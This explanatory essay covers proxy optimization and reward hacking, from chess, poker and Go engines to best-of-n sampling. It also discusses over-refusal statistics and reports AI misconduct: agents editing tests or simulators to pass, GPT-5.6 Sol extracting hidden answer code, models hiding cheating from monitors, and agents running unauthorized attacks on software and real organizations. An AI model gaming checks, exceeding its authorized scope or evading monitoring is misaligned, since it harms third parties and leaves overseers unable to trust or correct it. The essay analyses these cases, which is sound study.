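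In queen-against-rook endings, Leela's network made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate was rare. Training probably included few such positions, and mistakes in them hardly lower the average score. A program can therefore be close to the best possible average and still play some rare positions badly. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the example of a puzzle in which Black can force checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, Leela still estimated Black's chance of winning at 5.9%. It had devoted only 7.4% of its search to the winning first move, because the winning line involves a sacrifice that looks bad until the search finds the whole checkmating sequence.

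### A solved form of poker

A poker player has to bluff unpredictably, so there is no single correct move to compare each play against. Researchers instead measure a strategy's *exploitability*, which is how far its average result per hand falls below the game's value against the opponent best able to beat it. A strategy with zero exploitability has the best possible worst case.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a nearly optimal strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The program played against itself. At each decision point, it kept a running total of its regret for each action, which is how much better it would have done by choosing that action. It reset negative totals to zero and chose actions with larger totals more often. Over many rounds, its average strategy approaches the optimum. The game has about 14 trillion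 decision points, even after merging those that differ only by symmetry.

To decide when the strategy was good enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes), so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of

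5/√61,320,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds.

Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives about 0.001. If the strategy's exploitability is below this, a lifetime of play is too short to show reliably that the strategy is imperfect. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives the final exploitability as 0.000986 big blinds a hand.

Other researchers later found a gap in the proof that the algorithm converges, and *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) fixed it. The poker result did not depend on that proof, because Bowling and colleagues calculated the exploitability of the finished strategy directly. That calculation had seemed impossible for a game this large until *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster method.

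Beating the best human players is a much lower standard than playing almost perfectly. An earlier program, Polaris, won a match against professionals in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have beaten it by a wide margin. The solved strategy is almost optimal in the worst case, but it doesn't win as much as possible against weak players. Against someone who folds too often, a player could win more by bluffing more, at the risk of losing to an opponent who notices.

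### Superhuman Go programs that lose

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Husna and Müller tested it on endgame puzzles that split into separate local battles, which an exact solver can solve. On 22 hard problems from a book, KataGo's strong network chose a correct move 58% of the time, and 74% with a small search. On 126 easier positions, the figures were 94% and 98%.

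As the search grew longer, the success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle KataGo found a winning move with a small search and switched to a losing one after a longer search. In another it never found the only winning move, even after more than 200,000 search steps.

Small error rates add up over a game. A player who chooses correctly 98.3% of the time keeps a win through six independent decisions only about 90% of the time. Starting from winning positions in the easier set, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of full matches against the solver.

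Opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo exposed much larger weaknesses. Husna and Müller report that adversaries built by Wang and colleagues won over 99% of games when KataGo played without search and over 97% when it used some search. *Impartial Games* (2022) cites a finding that changes to a position can mislead KataGo even when the best move stays the same.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training score is weak evidence of how well it plays in positions that its own style rarely produces. An adversary can steer the game into such positions, much as an attacker can alter a photograph so that an accurate classifier mislabels it. Perfect play would leave an adversary nothing to exploit and would also beat ordinary opponents, so the rules of Go don't force a tradeoff between the two kinds of success. KataGo's defeats therefore show that it had a great deal of slack.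 The matches don't show whether a network of KataGo's size could do as well as possible at both.

### What a language model's training maximizes

Because nobody can look up the best possible answer to a request for advice, developers often train a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's choices between two answers and scores new ones. They then train a language model's policy to raise this score, which is a proxy for what people value.

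Training usually also includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*. If π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the new policy's, then

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the two policies are identical. If the starting model gave a particular answer half the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

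Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start from this penalized objective. With *r* for the reward and *b* for the weight of the penalty, training should maximize

average reward − *b* × KL(π, π₀).

The best policy is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) *e*<sup>*r*(*y*)/*b*</sup>/*Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for π₀ and substitute the result into the objective. The reward terms cancel, leaving *b* ln *Z* − *b* × KL(π, π\*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π\*.

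Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, and all other answers have a reward of 0. With *b* = 0.5, the best policy gives the rewarded answer only 6.9% of the time, compared with 99.6% when *b* = 0.1. A model can therefore maximize the penalized objective and still be far from the highest possible reward.

In practice a language model can only approximate π\*. Khalaf and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of a text, and their number grows exponentially with length.

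### Choosing the best of *n* answers

A simpler way to raise the score, without changing the model, is *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

To find how far this moves the policy, rank all possible answers by proxy score and let *u* be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The highest of *n* answers is below *u* only if all *n* are, which has probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>, so its density is *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. Since ln *u* averages −1/*n* for the chosen answer,

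KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 1,000 this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score and that no single answer is very common. Otherwise the true distance can be smaller.

A best-of-*n* policy may remain far from the proxy's maximum even with a thousand samples. Best-of-*n* multiplies an answer's probability by at most *n*, so if the highest-scoring answer has a starting probability of one in a million, best-of-1,000 finds it only about 0.1% of the time.

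### One attempt against many

Leela's search removed more than 98% of the strong network's mistakes without changing the network. Developers can look for similar slack in a language model by comparing the share of mathematical or programming problems it solves in one attempt with the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

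In an invented example of how training can change this gap, a model starts with a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| After training | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The large gap before training points to slack, because the model can already produce a correct answer to every problem but rarely does. Training used some of that slack and made the model six times as successful on one attempt. It also reduced the variety of solutions. Single attempts don't measure variety, but with 50 attempts the model now does worse than before. After training the gap is zero, yet the model is still 40 points below a perfect score, so the absence of a gap doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit.

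Lucky guesses can also create a gap. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25% right on one attempt, but has a 94% chance of getting a given question right at least once in ten attempts. That gap isn't evidence that the model could learn to answer the questions. A gap is better evidence when guessing rarely works and someone checks the reasoning as well as the answer.

### When the proxy rises and true reward falls

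In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiment on optimizing a reward model too far, which Neth compares with his own examples. They used a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for true reward, trained proxy reward models on preference labels from the gold model, and then optimized against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both scores. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose too, then peaked and fell.

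Khalaf and colleagues used the same design with a starting model of 1.4 billion parameters, very small by current standards. They trained much smaller proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some proxies produced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was to leave the starting model unchanged.

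In a simpler experiment, they made the proxy agree with true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. An idealized version is easy to calculate. Suppose that the proxy score is an answer's percentile, and that true reward equals it up to 0.95, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the very top. Under best-of-*n*, the average true reward is

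(19 − 20 × 0.95<sup>*n*+1</sup>)/(*n* + 1).

| Answers sampled | Distance (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.719 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.95 | 0.580 |
| 31 | 2.47 | 0.97 | 0.473 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 0.187 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.019 |

The proxy is correct on 95% of answers, but true reward peaks at six samples. With 31 or more samples, users would be better off with a single unselected answer.

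Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as *n* grows, so it can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This would be useful in practice, because a developer who found a peak could be sure there was no higher one at a larger *n*.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose answers are good if they fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. With *n* samples, the chance of getting a good answer is 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. It rises from 40% with one sample to 61% with three, falls to about 5% with 50, and climbs to 99% with 5,000.

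For best-of-*n*, the result does hold if true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy percentile rises. Let *r*(*u*) be the average true reward at percentile *u*, and *r*′(*u*) its slope. The rate at which average true reward changes with *n* is

∫ *r*′(*u*) *u*<sup>*n*</sup> (−ln *u*) d*u*.

As *n* grows, the factor *u*<sup>*n*</sup> gives relatively more weight to high percentiles. If *r* rises and then falls, weight moves from where its slope is positive to where it is negative, so the total can change sign only once, from positive to negative. If *r* falls and then rises, the total can change sign only once, from negative to positive.

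Developers can use the peak to decide how many answers to sample. Khalaf and colleagues estimate it with HedgeTune, a method that uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. They also tested a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring answer but sometimes a lower-scoring one. When the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of answers, the best version of this rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* once there were about 50 or more samples. Both methods require some true scores, so they don't work for a good that nobody measures.

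### Harm far from the optimum

The theorems about omitted goods describe complete optimization, but true reward can fall long before optimization is complete. In the polytope account, it can start to fall as soon as an optimizer reaches a face of the feasible set. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers, where the proxy is roughly right about three common answers but gives its highest scores to two rare, poor ones.

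Wahi calculates the best penalized policy as the penalty weakens. True reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67, when the average proxy score is about 0.79 out of a possible 1. True reward then falls to 0.40 when the proxy score reaches 0.92, and drops below its starting value at about 0.95. With a second proxy that overrates the most common answer, true reward falls from the start, because optimization only makes an already common mistake more frequent.

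A policy can therefore be worse than its starting model while still having plenty of room to raise its proxy score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) adopts a definition under which reward hacking occurs when optimizing a correlated proxy brings true reward below that of the starting policy. This definition covers such a case because it doesn't require the new policy to be near optimal.

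A proxy that looks reliable may not stay reliable, because developers can check how well it correlates with true reward only on behaviour that the starting policy produces. If the starting policy never takes some disastrous action, the proxy could rate that action as excellent and still correlate perfectly with true reward on the behaviour they checked.

For behaviour that the starting policy does produce, Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. Let *c* be their correlation and *P* the new policy's average proxy reward. The gain in true reward is then at least

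*cP* − √(1 − *c*²) × √(χ² − *P*²),

where χ² is another measure of distance from the starting policy, which grows especially fast when the new policy makes rare behaviour common. For best-of-*n* with percentile scores, χ² = (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1) and *P* = √3(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). With a correlation of 0.5, the formula guarantees that selection does no harm on average up to 5 samples. With a correlation of 0.9, it does so up to 29. The proxy in the table above has a correlation of exactly 0.9 with true reward, and it does harm from 31 samples on, so this guarantee leaves little to spare.

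Limiting the KL divergence gives a similar but looser guarantee. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors lie within a range of width *M*, a KL divergence of *d* nats can change the average error by at most *M*√(*d*/2). As long as the proxy hasn't fallen, true reward can't fall by more than this. At 0.02 nats, the limit is a tenth of *M*. At the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000, it is 1.7 times *M*, which is uninformative because the average error can't change by more than *M* anyway.

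A policy that moves further doesn't always do more harm, since it can move a long way in a direction where the proxy is accurate. Wahi uses this point to compare three ways of optimizing a language model. Training its weights can make extremely rare behaviour common. Selection can return only answers that the model already produces, but it can still concentrate on those that the proxy scores wrongly. Changing the standing instructions in a prompt can alter every later answer, and even a one-line change may have a large effect, so limiting the prompt's length doesn't limit how far the policy moves.

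Wahi's paper is mainly theoretical and contains no new experiments on language models, but it describes two incidents from prompt optimization. In one, a revised prompt copied an automated judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change, so the optimizer raised the proxy score without using any slack in the real task. In the other, corrupted labels led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules from the prompt, which made the system worse at its task.

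## More capable AI: wider choices or new things to lose

A more capable AI system has more options than a weaker one. Some of the new options are better in every respect, as better engines were for cars. Others raise the system's score by damaging something a weaker system couldn't affect, so a good that used to be safe by default can now be sacrificed.

### More options can lead to a worse choice

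Suppose an AI agent repairs a program and is scored on how many of 100 tests the program passes. A weak agent can repair enough to pass 60. A stronger agent can repair enough to pass 80, and it can also edit the other 20 tests so that they always pass. Let true utility be the number of unedited tests the program passes, plus 50 if people can still trust the tests.

| Option | Score | True utility |
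|---|---|---|
| Weak agent repairs the program | 60 | 110 |
| Strong agent repairs the program | 80 | 130 |
| Strong agent also edits the tests | 100 | 80 |

Adding options can't lower the highest true utility available, but it can lower the true utility of the option that scores highest, in this example from 110 to 80. The score never included the value of trustworthy tests, and the weak agent left the tests alone only because it couldn't edit them.

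### A thousand times more to share

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler makes the optimistic case. He expects AI to automate nearly every human task, including research, and so to expand production enormously. He asks how this would affect conflicts over resources.

Suppose two countries each hold half of everything, and each country's utility is the logarithm of what it has, so every doubling of its holdings adds the same utility. The table applies Drexler's reasoning to this case and shows how much each country's utility changes.

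| Growth in total resources | Each side, after an even split | Side that takes 90% | Side left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| Thousandfold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

With 50% growth, a country that takes 90% of the total leaves the other much worse off than before. With thousandfold growth, even the country with the small share ends up 200 times richer. The greedy country gains the same 0.59 over an even split in both cases, but in the second case it has far more to lose if its greed starts a war.

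Suppose a war would leave a country with only what it had at the start. After 50% growth, trying to take 90% is worthwhile as long as the chance of war is below 59%. After thousandfold growth, it is worthwhile only if the chance is below 8%. Drexler concludes that countries that expect such growth should aim for a division that seems reasonably fair to everyone.

The argument gives a reason to share only with groups that can make a grab for resources risky, however plentiful those resources are. Some goods also can't grow, since one country can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Drexler himself calls it a harder task to preserve everyone's relative status while also reducing oppression. Drexler (2024) restated the case in an essay with the same title and accepted that dividing resources may remain zero-sum even when their growth weakens the incentive to fight.

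### Sliding along the frontier

A gloomier argument uses the same picture but puts what people ultimately value on one axis and competitiveness (success at winning markets, elections or wars) on the other. Far from the frontier, many changes improve both. At the frontier, a society would have to choose between them, much as an employer and a new recruit can only haggle over salary once they have agreed on all the terms that suit them both. Groups that sacrifice other things for competitiveness would tend to win, so the society would move along the frontier, becoming more competitive but losing some of what people value.

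When the frontier moves outward, the goods people value can improve even as competition shrinks their share of resources. As in the Y model, let *A* be total resources and *s* the share that goes to those goods, so they receive *sA*. If *A* grows by 5% a year and competition shrinks *s* by 2% a year, *sA* still grows by about 3% a year. People could fail to notice the shrinking share for decades, because the goods they care about would keep improving. If growth stopped after 40 years and *s* kept shrinking at the same rate, those goods would be back at their original level about 60 years later.

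The shape of the frontier alone doesn't explain why a society would move towards competitiveness rather than away from it. The usual answer is that competitive groups spread by definition, and that much of what helps them spread, such as ignoring pollution or working people to exhaustion, harms other goods. That is plausible for some kinds of competition. But many markets reward firms for giving people what they want, and coalitions can outlaw some of the worst tactics, so competitiveness and human values need not always conflict.

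Another reply is that a society may be on the frontier for two goods while having plenty of slack in a third. People fighting over the first two could then improve the third with little opposition. Since nobody knows exactly where the frontier is, an apparent conflict may only mean that nobody has found the better option yet. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, a July 2025 talk by Joe Carlsmith, separates the easier versions of the problem from the hardest, in which good values have an inherent disadvantage in competition.

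### Does safety training make models less useful?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. If this training weakens abilities that people want, safety and usefulness conflict. Early results suggested that large models lose little. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that its training method made small models worse at many standard tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

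In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to a newer kind of model, one that had already learned to reason through problems step by step. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. Training on short, blunt refusals made them safer than training on examples with longer reasoning, but it also damaged their reasoning more.

This shows a tradeoff within one training method, which adds safety at the end, but it doesn't show that the models were on the frontier. A network trained only on refusals may lose some earlier skills for the same reason Lenski's bacteria lost unused abilities. Mixing reasoning problems into the safety training might prevent some of the loss.

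Needless refusals are the other common drawback. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) tested models on harmless requests that look dangerous and found that models that refused harmful requests more often usually refused harmless ones more often too. One would expect this if developers differ mainly in how cautious they make their models.

Suppose a model scores each request for danger and refuses any that score above a cut-off. A lower cut-off makes the model more cautious, while greater ability makes it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In both a weaker and a stronger model, scores for harmless requests average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread but average 2 in the weaker model and 3 in the stronger one.

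| Model | Cut-off | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Weaker | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Stronger | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

Lowering the weaker model's cut-off moves it along its frontier, while better judgement moves the frontier outward and improves both goods. OpenAI claims the second kind of improvement for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI calls this a "Pareto improvement".

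The claim is plausible, but it comes from the developer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. A new model can beat the old ones on such tests even if it makes as many mistakes in other conversations.

The improvement also covers only two goods. OpenAI reports that a third, monitorability, got worse, which a chart of safety against helpfulness would not show. Monitoring had relied partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI doesn't claim that the other gains caused this loss, so it may be a side effect of greater ability that better training could avoid.

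### More code, but not as many more releases

Software work offers a test of whether AI lets people produce more without lowering quality. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposals to change a program's code. Teams accepted about the same share of these proposals and later reversed about the same share. If the additional proposals had been much worse, we would expect teams to have rejected or reversed a larger share.

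These signs are good but incomplete. Developers usually reverse a change because it causes a visible problem, so code that works today but is hard to maintain may pass both tests. Reviewers also have twice as many proposals to read. If each takes as long to review as before, reviewers who were busy 45% of the time will be busy 94% of the time. In the queueing model of the doctor's clinic, the average number of proposals waiting or under review would rise from 0.8 to about 16. Reviewers could avoid this backlog by reading less carefully, but then quality would slip while acceptance rates stayed steady.

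Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%.

That gap could arise even if every line of the extra code were excellent, because the stages that AI didn't speed up would still limit output. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and design, testing and deciding what to build take the rest. Writing code 2.8 times as fast then reduces the total work to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77 of what it was, which allows 30% more releases.

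Both studies are therefore consistent with an expanding frontier, though one that moves much less than the volume of code suggests. They provide little evidence on whether anyone gave up a good that the studies didn't measure. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same programs for several years and measure security faults, time spent on repairs and how well the developers still understand their own code.

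### Harm that requires competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe the second effect of capability in a theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study agents that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes, and give conditions under which a very capable agent will cause a catastrophe while an agent that acts at random is safe.

One example is a coding agent at a power company. An agent that took random actions would struggle to get even one code change accepted. A very capable agent might be rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent could reduce outages by loosening those limits and change the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid would look more reliable while the risk of a catastrophic blackout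 grew.

The company could forbid this once somebody had thought of it. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list of possible failures is too long to write down in advance. They measure how much information about human preferences the objective must contain, and prove that a safe objective needs at least

*D*/*a* bits.

Here *a* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. This chance is averaged over the environments the agent might face, and *a* is its value for the outcome where it is highest. *D* measures how far the required level of safety is above what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective. If the required level is 0.5 and the arbitrary objective yields 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits.

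The conclusion depends on *a*. If it is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If it is one in a trillion, the objective needs 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think real outcomes are so specific that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but their proof doesn't establish this judgement about the world. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem allows an agent to generalize within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People generalize much more widely, and AI systems may too.

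They also prove that an agent with limited capability can do better than no agent at all, even with a very imperfect objective. This matches the curves in which true reward rises before it falls. The proof shows only that a suitable objective and limit exist, so a developer can't use it to find that limit.

In earlier experiments, stronger agents had done worse by human standards. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings, varying the agents' size, training time and other aspects of capability. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold.

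In one setting, an agent drove a car that was joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car join, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, since one car never arrived. The agents were tiny by current standards and acted only in simulation, so the experiments show that the effect can happen, but not how often it does in modern systems.

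### A network that older models could not break into

Computer security gives a recent example of a good that has come within reach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-5.6 Sol never gained control of the target, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A typical success took GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and $168.

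The models had permission to attack this network, so the result is evidence of ability rather than misbehaviour. It is limited evidence about real companies because no human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Real networks are also usually larger and rely on cloud services.

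Still, the network was safe from Sol whatever Sol was trying to do, whereas its safety from Astra depends on what Astra is trying to do, what Astra's developer blocks and how well the network is defended.

### Cheating on tests

Whether agents use harmful options without permission is a separate question. It came up in June when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

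| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these a reliable measure of what Sol can do. The model looks at least 20 times as capable on the raw score as it does when every cheat counts as a failure. METR adds that the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat.

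Cheating doesn't simply increase with ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that all five models studied sometimes tried to cheat in computer security tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that both ability and training methods shape the behaviour.

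But AISI also points out that the same rate of cheating can become more harmful as models improve, because a more capable model can do more damage and hide it better. In one test, which an error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt failed because those systems were secure. A weaker model with the same persistence might not have got that far, and a stronger one might have succeeded.

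### Agents that go beyond their instructions

In September 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on outside software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this behaviour, and Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

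OpenAI's own tests seem to show the opposite. The company reports that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than Sol does, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Both results can be correct, because completing an attack takes both willingness and skill. To illustrate with invented rates of trying and succeeding, if Sol tried in 42% of runs and succeeded in 15% of its attempts, it would complete an attack in 6.3% of runs. If Astra tried in only 30% but nearly always succeeded, it would complete one in about 29%. Greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, since AISI reports that Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned activity more often. The tests also covered different situations, and a model can behave better in ordinary coding work but worse in the rare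 cases where a serious attack would help it finish its task.

Some agents have also acted outside simulations. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its security tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". OpenAI said that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved models from another developer.

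In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also links the decision to such behaviour. OpenAI therefore gave up some speed for safety, at least temporarily. The delay doesn't show that the model's abilities conflicted with its obedience, since a company would also delay a product to fix an ordinary fault.

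### Are these faults that developers can fix?

On one view, we can learn little about capability from these events. The tests were badly set up or the training rewarded the wrong things, and developers can correct either problem without making their models less able. If that is right, the models were well inside the frontier, and developers neglected the models' respect for limits when they could have improved it without sacrificing capability.

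Anthropic's account of its own incidents supports much of this. Four of its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The tests had been connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions said they were not. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced one underlying problem, a tendency to explain away evidence that the target was real.

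But the setup does not fully explain the incidents. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures, then revised this after a longer investigation. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's responses acknowledged that harm was more likely, but it mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single root cause, and a 30% rate of severe harm in a test is still high. In AISI's simulations, Astra occasionally completed attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems.

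According to OpenAI, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in the test behind the August incident, so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those a human attacker would have. Isolating the agents would have made the test safer but less realistic, so better isolation can involve a tradeoff even when better training doesn't.

A model that respects its limits will also score lower on some tasks. If a test has no permitted solution, an agent that cheats may pass it while an honest one fails. The honest agent is no less able, and its developer loses only points on a faulty measure. Similarly, a customer who asks for something impossible is better served by an honest report of failure than by a forged success. Most of the evidence so far fits a conflict between the score and everything else better than one between ability and restraint.

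It is harder to know when developers have fixed the problem, because they can train against only the misbehaviour they detect. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI reported it. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In AISI's cheating study, models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or hide it better, and the decline in monitorability that OpenAI reports for Astra makes it harder to tell which.
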